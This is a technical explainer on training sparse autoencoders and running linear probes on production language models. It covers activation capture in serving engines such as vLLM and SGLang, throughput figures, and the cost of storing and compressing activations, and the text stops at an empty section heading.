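# Interpretability Tooling for Production Models: Training Sparse Autoencoders and Running Probes at Scale

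## Activations, sparse autoencoders and probes: what the tooling handles

Interpretability tooling is software that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and turns them into something a person or another program can use. Its two main tools are the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a long list of candidate concepts, and the probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers developed both on small networks that were easy to inspect. Large commercial models are harder to inspect because they often span several processors and run on software built for speed, which discards most activations moments after computing them.

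### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of d numbers. The width d is fixed for a given model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives widths of hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

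The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens; the feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a vector of the same width and adds it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at one layer as two sums, leaving out some rescaling steps:

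x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 40-layer model produces 40,000 residual-stream activations. The 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model from Meta, has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so one activation takes about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) use this model as an example in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*.

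Reading these numbers one at a time reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream's coordinate system and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate has no special meaning. Individual neurons inside the feed-forward block are not much easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

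A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activations. Both sparse autoencoders and linear probes rest on the hypothesis that meaningful concepts correspond to such directions. Bricken and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for it, but they take no position on whether models are fundamentally built out of these directions or the directions are a convenient description after the fact.

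### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. The number of features, called the dictionary width, is larger than the activation dimension d, often much larger. The language model stays frozen while the SAE trains on copies of its activations.

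Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations in a form that many later designs modify. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of d weights, aᵢ is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. ReLU is the sparsifying step. It turns negative results into zero and leaves positive results unchanged. Other designs use a different rule here, such as keeping only the k largest results.

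The decoder adds up the active features' directions dᵢ, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. It multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ gives fewer active features but loses information,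 while a low λ gives accurate reconstructions that are harder to interpret.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the activation is x = (3, 4, 1, 2) and the dictionary holds six directions of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same six directions, and all the constants are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
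| 2 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder computes 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 1.32, 1.76), which differs from x = (3, 4, 1, 2) by a squared error of 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × (5.0 + 2.2) = 0.72, so the loss is 0.88. A dictionary of the four coordinate axes would reconstruct x perfectly, with strengths 3, 4, 1 and 2, but its penalty would be 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. For this activation, the loss is therefore lower with two features and a small error than with four features and no error.

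The features' meanings come from an analyst looking at texts after training, not from this arithmetic, and the analyst can be wrong. Suppose the texts on which feature 1 is strongest are all contracts, and those on which feature 2 is strongest are all in French. An analyst would then interpret the toy activation as a token in a French contract, with the contract feature stronger than the French one.

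Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The number of features active on a token, called L0, averaged fewer than 300. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, a measure called explained variance, but did not capture the remaining variation of up to 35%.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns from a model's activations to detect one property of the text or of the model's behaviour. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. A linear probe consists of d weights w and a constant b. It computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

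p = σ(w · x + b)

The probe flags an activation if p exceeds a threshold τ. For the earlier toy activation, with w = (0.5, 0.25, −0.5, 0.5) and b = −2, the weighted sum is 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 3. Adding b gives 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The probe therefore flags this activation at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.9. Whoever sets τ decides how many false alarms to accept for each case caught.

A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes for its Gemini models. The researchers ran prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, collected the activations at one layer near the middle, and adjusted the probe's parameters until its outputs matched the labels as closely as possible. A prompt has many tokens but needs a single verdict, so the simplest probe averages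 the weighted sums over all of them. More complex architectures combine the tokens differently.

A single SAE feature has nearly the same form as a linear probe: a weighted sum, a constant and a cut-off. To train a probe, a person first chooses one property to detect and gathers labelled examples. SAE training needs no labels and produces thousands or millions of directions at once, but someone must then interpret each one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as unsupervised and expensive, with the aim of decomposing the activations completely. It describes probes as typically restricted to the domain of their training data, though they sometimes generalise surprisingly well. An essay on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that may represent cats in biology, cats as pets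 and cats as a metaphor along different directions, so that a probe trained on examples of one may miss the others.

An SAE is also far larger than a linear probe and takes far more compute to run. On the OPT model above, a probe needs 5,120 multiplications per token. The smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1,048,576 features. An SAE of that size on the OPT model would need about 5.4 billion multiplications per token for its encoder alone, and its encoder and decoder together would hold about 10.7 billion weights, compared with 13 billion in the model itself. A team that knows what it wants to detect and can collect examples of it has a strong reason to start with a probe. An SAE is more attractive when the team doesn't know what to look for.

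### Serving engines, prefill and decode

Sparse autoencoders and probes both take activations as input, and a model in production computes its activations inside a serving engine, which is software that runs one model for many users at high speed. Examples include SGLang and vLLM, which Kwon and colleagues built. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes vLLM's work as a loop of three stages: select which requests to advance, run the model on them, then append the new tokens and release finished requests.

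Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the engine runs the model over the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the text at every step, the engine stores each token's key and value vectors from every attention block in the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache takes about 40 GiB for a single prompt of 128,000 tokens.

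Prefill uses each weight on many tokens at once, so it is usually limited by the processor's arithmetic speed. Decode has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce one token per request, and the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Engines therefore process many users' requests in the same step, so that they can read the weights once for the whole batch. Requests join and leave the batch between steps, and vLLM lays their tokens end to end in one long sequence.

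The engine does not keep the residual stream, and the KV cache is no substitute for it, so a tool has to copy the vectors while the model is running. The tool also has to work out which user's text each row of the batch belongs to. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes how an engine can reuse the cached history of a multi-round conversation and process only the newly added tokens. An engine that does this computes no new activations for the old tokens.

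A probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it must run during decode, while a probe on the user's prompt can run during prefill. SAE training data can come entirely from prefill, even when the text is the model's own output, because an engineer can generate the replies first and then run them through the model as finished documents.

### The pipeline from capture to live use

Capture is the first of six stages, each of which depends on what the one before it hands over.

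| Stage | Work | Handed to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Copy activations out of the running model | Vectors, each with a record of its document and token position |
| Store | Write the vectors to disk and shuffle them; for a probe, attach the labels | Training batches in random order |
| Train | Fit the SAE or the probe | Encoder and decoder weights, or the probe's w and b |
| Label | Find the texts on which each SAE feature is strongest, and describe what they share | Features with descriptions and example texts |
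| Test | Measure reconstruction and usefulness for an SAE, error rates on unseen prompts for a probe | An approved SAE or probe, with thresholds for any detector |
| Serve | Run the probe or selected features on live requests | Scores that can trigger a log entry, a closer check or a refusal |

Probes skip the labelling stage because people supply their labels before training, but labelling SAE features requires going back to the stored data. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the company keeps its captured activations in cloud storage and reads them again to find example texts for millions of features. Those texts are the main evidence of what a feature means, so a mistake in the recorded token positions would attach descriptions to the wrong words, and the reconstruction loss would not reveal it. The same post explains that activations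 are shuffled because an SAE that receives them in their original order can learn patterns that come from the order alone.

SAEs are harder to test than probes. Researchers can compare a probe's outputs with human labels, but Shu and colleagues note that no ground truth exists for an SAE's dictionary, so researchers have to rely on indirect measures. Probes also add little computation at serving time, because the model has already computed the activations they use. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes for detecting misuse that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

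The models that supply the activations have grown quickly. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Eight months later Templeton and colleagues published their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 256 times as many features as the largest of those dictionaries. By 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire had captured activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, in a single overnight run described in its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

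## Reading activations out of a serving engine

Researchers usually capture activations with a PyTorch hook. PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, represents a model as nested modules, such as layers and attention blocks. A hook is a function attached to one module. Each time the module finishes, PyTorch passes the module's output to the hook, which copies it to CPU memory. For a small model that processes one document at a time, this takes a few lines of code and produces a matrix with one row per token, in reading order.

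In a serving engine, the same hook can more than double the time per step, and the rows it collects come from many users' texts at once. Some activations may be missing because engines skip some computations to save time.

### Synchronous copies and CUDA graphs

A GPU and its host CPU normally work at the same time. The CPU runs the Python program and queues small GPU programs, called kernels, while the GPU works through the queue. A hook that copies a tensor to CPU memory breaks this overlap. The CPU has to wait until the GPU has produced the tensor, and the GPU then sits idle until the CPU queues more work. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a capture library called DMI-Lib and measures the slowdown from hooks on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. With a batch of 64 prompts of 128 tokens each, PyTorch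 hooks made prefill steps take 114.4% longer and decode steps 116.7% longer.

Hooks also conflict with CUDA graphs. A decode step is so short that queueing its kernels one by one takes a noticeable share of the time. Engines therefore record the whole sequence of kernels once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single command. A replay repeats the GPU work but does not run the Python code that queued it, so a Python hook that fired during recording does nothing afterwards. The engine has to give up the graph to keep such a hook working. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents a plug-in that captures activations from vLLM. When Yu and colleagues tested it at one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. They attribute the delay to synchronous copies and the loss of graph replay.

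CUDA graphs used to matter mainly for decode, where the batch size changes little from step to step. According to SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* documentation, the engine now also uses them by default for prefill on supported configurations. It splits the model into pieces, roughly one per layer, and records each piece for a fixed set of lengths. At runtime it pads the batch to the next recorded length. A batch of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,024, so a capture tool inside a piece would also collect 24 rows of padding that it would have to discard. By August 2026, LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) also covered graphs that span the entire prefill pass.

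With SGLang's "breakable" graphs, a developer can work around this problem by marking a function to run as ordinary Python between two recorded segments. According to SGLang's *Breakable CUDA graph*, the function reads from the graph's fixed memory buffers, which hold new values at each replay. A function that captures activations could run this way, but it would need to copy those values before the next replay overwrites them, and a synchronous copy would still stall the GPU.

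### Matching rows to tokens

Under continuous batching, unrelated requests share one tensor, so if three requests contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens, a hook receives 12 rows with no boundaries marked. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, reads the boundaries (here 0, 5, 8 and 12) and the request IDs from vLLM's own records, then extracts each request's rows. Mistakes in this step are easy to miss because every row is a valid activation of some token. In 2025, an SGLang user reported that the engine attached prefill activations to the wrong requests in a batch, although a batch of one worked correctly.

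Serving engines split long documents into chunks so that a single prompt can't fill the GPU's memory or hold up other requests. With a chunk size of 4,096, a document of 10,000 tokens passes through the model in three chunks of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,808 tokens. Counting from zero, row 100 of the last chunk is token 8,292 of the document. A capture tool therefore has to record where each chunk starts and join the chunks' activations afterwards.

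Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the KV cache for that text, so a hook receives no rows for it. In the discussion of SGLang's proposed code change *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025), a user sent the same prompt repeatedly and got back activations for only one token.

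An engineer collecting SAE training data can turn prefix caching off, but the engine must then recompute any openings that prompts share. This adds much more computation on live traffic, where the same instructions may precede every request. vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O*, a February 2026 proposal for an extension, describes prefix caching as effectively unavailable to services that need activations as input or output. The alternative to turning caching off is to store the activations next to the cached keys and values, which takes up GPU memory.

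Newer models let engines skip even more computation. LMSYS (2026) describes how SGLang runs DeepSeek V4.1, whose layers 21 to 39 reuse compressed keys and values from layer 20. During prefill, the engine runs layers 0 to 20 on every token, but runs layers 21 to 39 on at most the last 128 tokens of each request in a chunk. If one request fills a chunk of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 2% of its tokens have an activation at layer 30. An SAE for that layer would need an engine that runs the later layers on every token.

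### Partial sums and missing attention scores

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial output for a block, and the engine then adds these partial outputs. If one GPU computes (1, 4) and another computes (2, −1), the block's output is (3, 3), but a hook placed before the addition would save only one of the two partial outputs. After the addition, every GPU holds the same complete vector, so a hook running on all eight GPUs of a server would save eight identical copies. *vLLM-Lens* captures activations after the addition, on only one GPU in the group.

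Attention scores are harder to obtain. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a layer with 32 attention heads, the full table would take about 4.1 gigabytes at two bytes per score. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid writing this table to the GPU's main memory by computing the scores in small blocks and discarding them after use. To capture the scores, a researcher has to switch to a slower attention implementation or modify the kernel. This affects people who study attention patterns more than people who train SAEs or probes on the residual stream.

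### Goodfire's capture run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire dealt with most of these obstacles by narrowing the task. It needed activations from only one layer, for texts that already existed, so it only had to run prefill. It chose to modify SGLang because it judged that this would take smaller changes than modifying vLLM. It also left out support for CUDA graphs, which mostly helped decode. Someone repeating the work on a current version of SGLang would have to turn off the prefill graphs or make the capture code compatible with them.

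The model ran on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. Goodfire captured the residual stream right after the engine had added the feed-forward block's output, so each vector was already complete. The vectors then moved through the following steps:

1. The forward pass copies the activations into a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory that the program reserves in advance. This copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU, and the model can continue with the next layer.
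2. The program adds a small record to a ring buffer in CPU memory, a fixed-size queue that reuses its slots. The record holds a reference to the staged tensor, information about which tokens it contains, and a marker that shows when the GPU has finished the copy.
3. A separate CPU thread takes the record, waits for the marker, and copies the tensor into pinned CPU memory. The operating system keeps pinned memory at a fixed physical address, which lets the GPU transfer data there without stopping its other work.
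4. A writer thread splits the batch into its separate documents and works out each token's position from the chunk records. It labels every piece with a document ID, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Only the first two steps are on the model's critical path. The others can briefly run faster or slower than the model without delaying it.

Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU server. Ten servers therefore process 140,000 tokens per second and finish 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, which matches the company's figure. The total is about 476 GPU-hours. A single server would have taken two and a half days.

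The comparisons with slower methods are less exact. Goodfire's post states that processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take over a year, but it would take about 347 days. The post also estimates that a more naive method on the same hardware would take close to a week, or about 500 tokens per second on each server. That would make the modified engine about 28 times as fast, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the post does not describe the slower method.

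Goodfire also doesn't explain what happens if the disk falls behind long enough to fill the buffers. An overnight job can pause until the disk catches up, but pausing live traffic would delay users' replies, so the capture system needs a rule for what to do when data arrives faster than the disk can write it.

### Data rates for one layer and for all layers

The amount of data depends mainly on how many layers the tool captures. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, uses the example of Qwen3-8B, whose activations hold 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, four layers of an 8,192-token text take 268 megabytes. The model has 36 layers, and a tool can also capture tensors inside each one. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a post by the DMI-Lib developers, counts 37 tensors per request when vLLM's built-in feature captures every available position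 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. DMI-Lib's largest standard setting for vLLM captures about 438 tensors per pass, with about 13 times as many numbers per token as the built-in feature.

The table below applies these figures to Qwen3-8B at 14,000 tokens per second, the speed of one Goodfire server. The last row assumes that the ratio of 13 also holds for this model.

| Captured tensors | Data per token | Data per second |
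|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8.2 KB | 0.11 GB |
| Residual stream, four layers | 33 KB | 0.46 GB |
| Residual stream, all 36 layers | 295 KB | 4.1 GB |
| About 13 times as much, with tensors inside the layers | 3.8 MB | 54 GB |

The PCIe link between an Nvidia H100 GPU and its host carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Capturing one layer uses well under 1% of that, while the capture in the last row uses nearly all of it. A model of this size can also run prefill much faster than 14,000 tokens per second, and the data rate rises in proportion. The difficulty in capturing one layer is therefore timing and bookkeeping, but capturing everything is limited by the hardware.

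### DMI-Lib

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to capture almost any tensor during both prefill and decode while still using CUDA graphs. Its basic unit is the HookPoint, a module that researchers add to the model's code in two lines. When the computation reaches a HookPoint, a kernel copies the tensor to another part of GPU memory. Unlike a Python callback, the copy runs on the GPU, so it becomes part of the recorded graph and runs at every replay.

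The copied data goes into a ring buffer in GPU memory. The kernel then writes a 64-byte description of the tensor's location and size into a second ring, placed where the CPU can read it with little overhead. Neither ring contains the request IDs or token positions. The engine chooses the batch before the step begins, so DMI-Lib lists them on the CPU in advance, in the order in which the HookPoints will fire. A CPU thread monitors the second ring, fetches finished tensors in batches, and pairs each one with the next entry on the list.

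With tensor parallelism, each GPU has its own pair of rings and saves whatever it holds, along with its position in the group. The user joins the pieces later. This avoids extra communication between GPUs and lets the user capture tensors that are never complete on any single GPU. Goodfire's method does not capture such tensors.

A larger ring can absorb a short burst, but it only delays the problem if the model keeps producing data faster than the link can carry it. Users therefore choose in advance which HookPoints to activate, and the inactive ones add no work. They also choose a policy for when the link can't keep up. The default policy keeps all the data and makes the model wait. The best-effort policy stops capturing some requests in the batch, either the most recent arrivals or those that don't match a pattern set by the user. It passes the GPU a list of rows to keep, so the recorded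 graph stays the same.

Yu and colleagues tested the library with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on an H100. The offline tests ran 500 requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations through Hugging Face Transformers. The online tests sent between 1 and 256 requests per second to vLLM for 30 seconds at a time. The prefill-only tests pushed the link towards its limit.

| Test | Captured tensors | Slowdown with DMI-Lib | Slowdown with alternatives |
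|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | One per layer, plus two | 1.0–3.3% | 20.0–42.5% for the best alternative, a hand-written Hugging Face loop |
| Offline | Seven per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34.0–59.8% for PyTorch hooks; 54.1–71.2% for the research library nnsight |
| Online, moderate load | Residual stream at every layer | About 6% on average | About double the time per output token for TensorRT-LLM's debug feature at low load |
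| Prefill only | A small set | 12.9–31.6% | Not reported |
| Prefill only | All 325 HookPoints, including attention scores | 574.9–725.9% | 807.0% for PyTorch hooks |

The offline overhead figures are low partly because they were measured on Hugging Face Transformers, which *vLLM-Lens* describes as about ten times slower than vLLM. Slower inference leaves more time to move each tensor. The prefill-only results are a better guide to the overhead of collecting SAE training data, which also comes from prefill. On that workload, even a small set of HookPoints added more overhead than the 0.4–6.8% that the paper's summary gives for offline use.

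In one test under overload, the best-effort policy, which drops data, cut the slowdown from 692.0% to 55.8%. Using memory for a two-gigabyte ring slightly reduced the number of requests compiled Qwen3-14B could process at once, from 124 to 116. A test of Qwen3-14B on up to four GPUs, again with Hugging Face, showed a slowdown of 1.72–3.3%. The tests covered models only up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how the library would perform on a model the size of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters spread over eight GPUs.

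### Numerical effects of capture

Capturing a tensor can change the model's output slightly, even if the tool never modifies the tensor. Compilers often merge several operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A HookPoint between two such operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in the model's storage format, usually 16-bit bf16. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so a value of 1.003 is rounded to 1 before the next operation uses it.

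Yu and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM by comparing the outputs bit by bit. With bf16, HookPoints on the query and key vectors inside the attention block changed the output, while those on the value vectors, the attention block's output, the feed-forward block and the final token scores did not. With 32-bit storage, HookPoints at every position they could reach, including the residual stream, left the output unchanged. They could not reach the attention scores because of the fused kernels.

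A team monitoring a model can therefore often choose a capture point that leaves users' replies unchanged. Schmitt-Ulms warns that activations from Hugging Face and vLLM differ slightly for the same model, which can introduce errors when a team trains on one and deploys on the other. The DeepSeek shortcut could have a larger effect. LMSYS calls part of the method an approximation and notes that recomputed activations can differ from those of a full prefill. It is therefore best to train a probe or SAE on activations from the same engine and settings that will supply its input in deployment.

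### Capture features in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM has had a built-in capture feature since version 0.18. It builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. Some draft models take the large model's residual-stream activations, which the engines call hidden states, as their input, so vLLM already had code to pass them along. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the new feature adds a dummy draft model that proposes nothing useful and only stores the hidden states in its own part of the KV cache. vLLM then manages them like any other cached data. If it reuses a cached prefix, the hidden states for that prefix are still there.

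The first version saved only the prompt's activations and made the model wait during disk writes. The current version, described in vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, can also save activations for generated tokens, and it writes to disk in background threads. It requires chunked prefill to be off, although Schmitt-Ulms had listed chunked prefill among the features the design makes possible. Long prompts must therefore be processed in one pass, which takes more memory and can delay other users. This is acceptable for an offline run but a serious restriction on a busy public service.

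SGLang has several simpler options, including settings that return hidden states with each response, write chosen layers to disk for debugging, or attach PyTorch hooks from a configuration file. Returning activations in a response is practical only for small amounts, because four layers of one long text can take hundreds of megabytes. The hooks have the weaknesses of any Python hook. According to SGLang's *Model Hooks*, the engine also logs a warning and starts normally if the name in the configuration matches no module, so a spelling mistake can produce a long run with no data.

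*vLLM-Lens* is the more complete option for probes on large models. It handles tensor parallelism and models spread over several servers, and it can capture activations for selected requests in a batch. Its developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B and captured the residual stream at one layer for every token. This took about 20% longer than plain vLLM, while Hugging Face took about eight times as long as *vLLM-Lens*. They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in less than four and a half minutes on four servers with four H100s each. They acknowledge tuning the software on the same cluster they used for the benchmarks, which may favour it.

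The plug-in works only with the residual stream, and adding other capture points requires editing its source code. Its 20% overhead for one layer isn't directly comparable to DMI-Lib's 6% for all layers because the tests used different models and loads. Still, the Kimi-K2.5 run is evidence that an existing open tool can read activations from a trillion-parameter model without a custom fork of the engine.

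## Storing, shuffling and reusing activations

Each of Goodfire's eight-GPU servers produced about 200 megabytes of activations per second from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, so ten servers filled tens of terabytes overnight. SAE training reads this data in random order, often many times. Disk space and read speed can limit the work as much as the GPUs do.

### Storage size

Four numbers determine the size of a set of activations:

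bytes = tokens × layers × d × bytes per number

Kimi K2 Thinking has a width d of 7,168. For one layer and 3 billion tokens, at two bytes per number, the formula gives

3,000,000,000 × 1 × 7,168 × 2 ≈ 43 terabytes (TB).

Goodfire reports that its stored activations take up about 33 TB after compression, 23% less than before, or about 12 bits per number instead of 16. The company doesn't name its compression method, but a lossless one could achieve this. The bf16 format uses eight of its 16 bits for each number's exponent, and those bits compress well because most activations have exponents in a narrow range. Activations from all 61 layers of the model would take up 2.6 petabytes before compression.

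*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger collection of more than 400 SAEs, trained on Google's open Gemma 2 models. The SAEs cover three places in every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The team stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter model's width of 3,584, the formula gives 115 TB for one place in one layer. This agrees with their figure of about 100 tebibytes (TiB), since a tebibyte is 1.1 TB. The whole project took about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of storage.

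Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the new suite took about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as its predecessor. The company doesn't break down this total, but much of the growth probably comes from wider coverage, since the new suite includes every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Storing or recomputing

A team can avoid storage by computing activations during SAE training and discarding them after use. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, takes this approach because each activation needs about 8 kilobytes, compared with 2 bytes for the token it came from. The language model fills a buffer with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. Once the SAE has used half the buffer, the language model refills it and the program shuffles it again. SAE training stops during every refill.

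This approach becomes expensive when a team trains many SAEs, because the language model has to run again for each one. Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately, with about five for each combination of model, place and width. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would still recompute activations if disk space were limited, if the disks were slow, or if they knew the exact training settings in advance.

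That estimate depends on the price of storage. Regenerating the Kimi K2 Thinking activations would take about 476 GPU-hours. At illustrative prices of $2 per GPU-hour and $20 per terabyte per month, regeneration would cost about $950 and storing 33 TB would cost $660 a month. Storage would then save money only if the team reused the data within about six weeks. A company with its own hard drives may pay far less for storage, which would bring its costs closer to Lieberum and colleagues' estimate.

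Stored activations also have to reach the SAE fast enough. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, and each batch takes up 59 megabytes for the 9-billion-parameter model. An SAE with 131,000 features needed 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPU chips, so the disks had to supply 1.3 gigabytes per second. SAEs with fewer features finish each batch sooner, so they need faster disks.

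Training ten SAEs separately on the same activations would multiply this demand by ten. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up shared servers, each of which reads one slice of the data into a buffer and sends batches to all the training jobs. If one job falls behind, the server can reread its slice to supply the missing batches. The jobs no longer receive identical data in the same order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less exact, but the team considered the efficiency gain well worth it.

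Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, measured both approaches for their library, which trains cross-layer transcoders. These dictionaries need activations from every layer at once. Reading stored activations was faster than computing them, and computing them was faster than creating the stored copy. Storage therefore pays off only after enough reuse. If g is the time to compute the whole dataset, w the extra time to write it and r the time to read it back, then n uses take:

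recomputing: n × g

storing: g + w + n × r

Storing is faster once the number of uses, n, exceeds (g + w) / (g − r). Suppose computing the activations takes g = 10 hours, writing them adds w = 5, and reading them takes r = 1. The break-even point is then 15 / 9 ≈ 1.7, so storing is faster from the second use. If slow disks raise the reading time to 8 hours, the break-even point rises to 7.5. If reading takes as long as computing, storing is never faster.

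Draye and colleagues plot the break-even points on a chart but give no counts in their text. The chart includes curves for several machines creating the stored copy in parallel. In the example above, four machines would cut the initial 15 hours to less than four hours. This lowers the break-even point in elapsed time, but the total work stays the same.

### Compression

*CLT-Forge* can also shrink activations by storing each number in a single byte, a format called int8. The program chooses a scale factor for each layer, divides every number by it and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. With a scale factor of 0.1, 3.14 becomes 31, which the program later reads back as 3.1, and 0.04 becomes 0. The scale factor usually has to be large enough to cover the largest value in the layer, so a few extreme values can erase much of the detail in the ordinary ones.

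A general-purpose compressor can then shrink the data further without additional loss. *CLT-Forge* offers LZ4, which is fast, and zstd, which writes more slowly but produces smaller files. Draye and colleagues consider zstd attractive because a program writes the files once and may read them many times.

They report that int8 with zstd makes the data up to 3.6 times smaller, and that for one training run on 300 million tokens, it cut the Llama-3.2-1B activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. These figures don't quite agree, because a factor of 3.6 would leave about 5.6 TB.

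The starting size is also uncertain. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so storing one vector per layer at two bytes per number takes 19.7 TB. A cross-layer transcoder trains on both the inputs and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, and storing both would take 39 TB. Anyone planning a similar run can estimate disk space from the formula and test the compression on a sample.

The loss of accuracy matters more than the exact compression factor. Draye and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 12.5% for int8 but don't define it. If rounding moves each vector by 12.5% of its length, the squared error is only 1.6% of the vector's squared length, which is small compared with what a sparse dictionary loses anyway. If 12.5% is the squared error, it is about half the 20–30% of variation that their trained transcoders fail to capture. They don't compare transcoders trained with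 and without compression. A team could run this comparison on a small dictionary before discarding the original data.

### Shuffling

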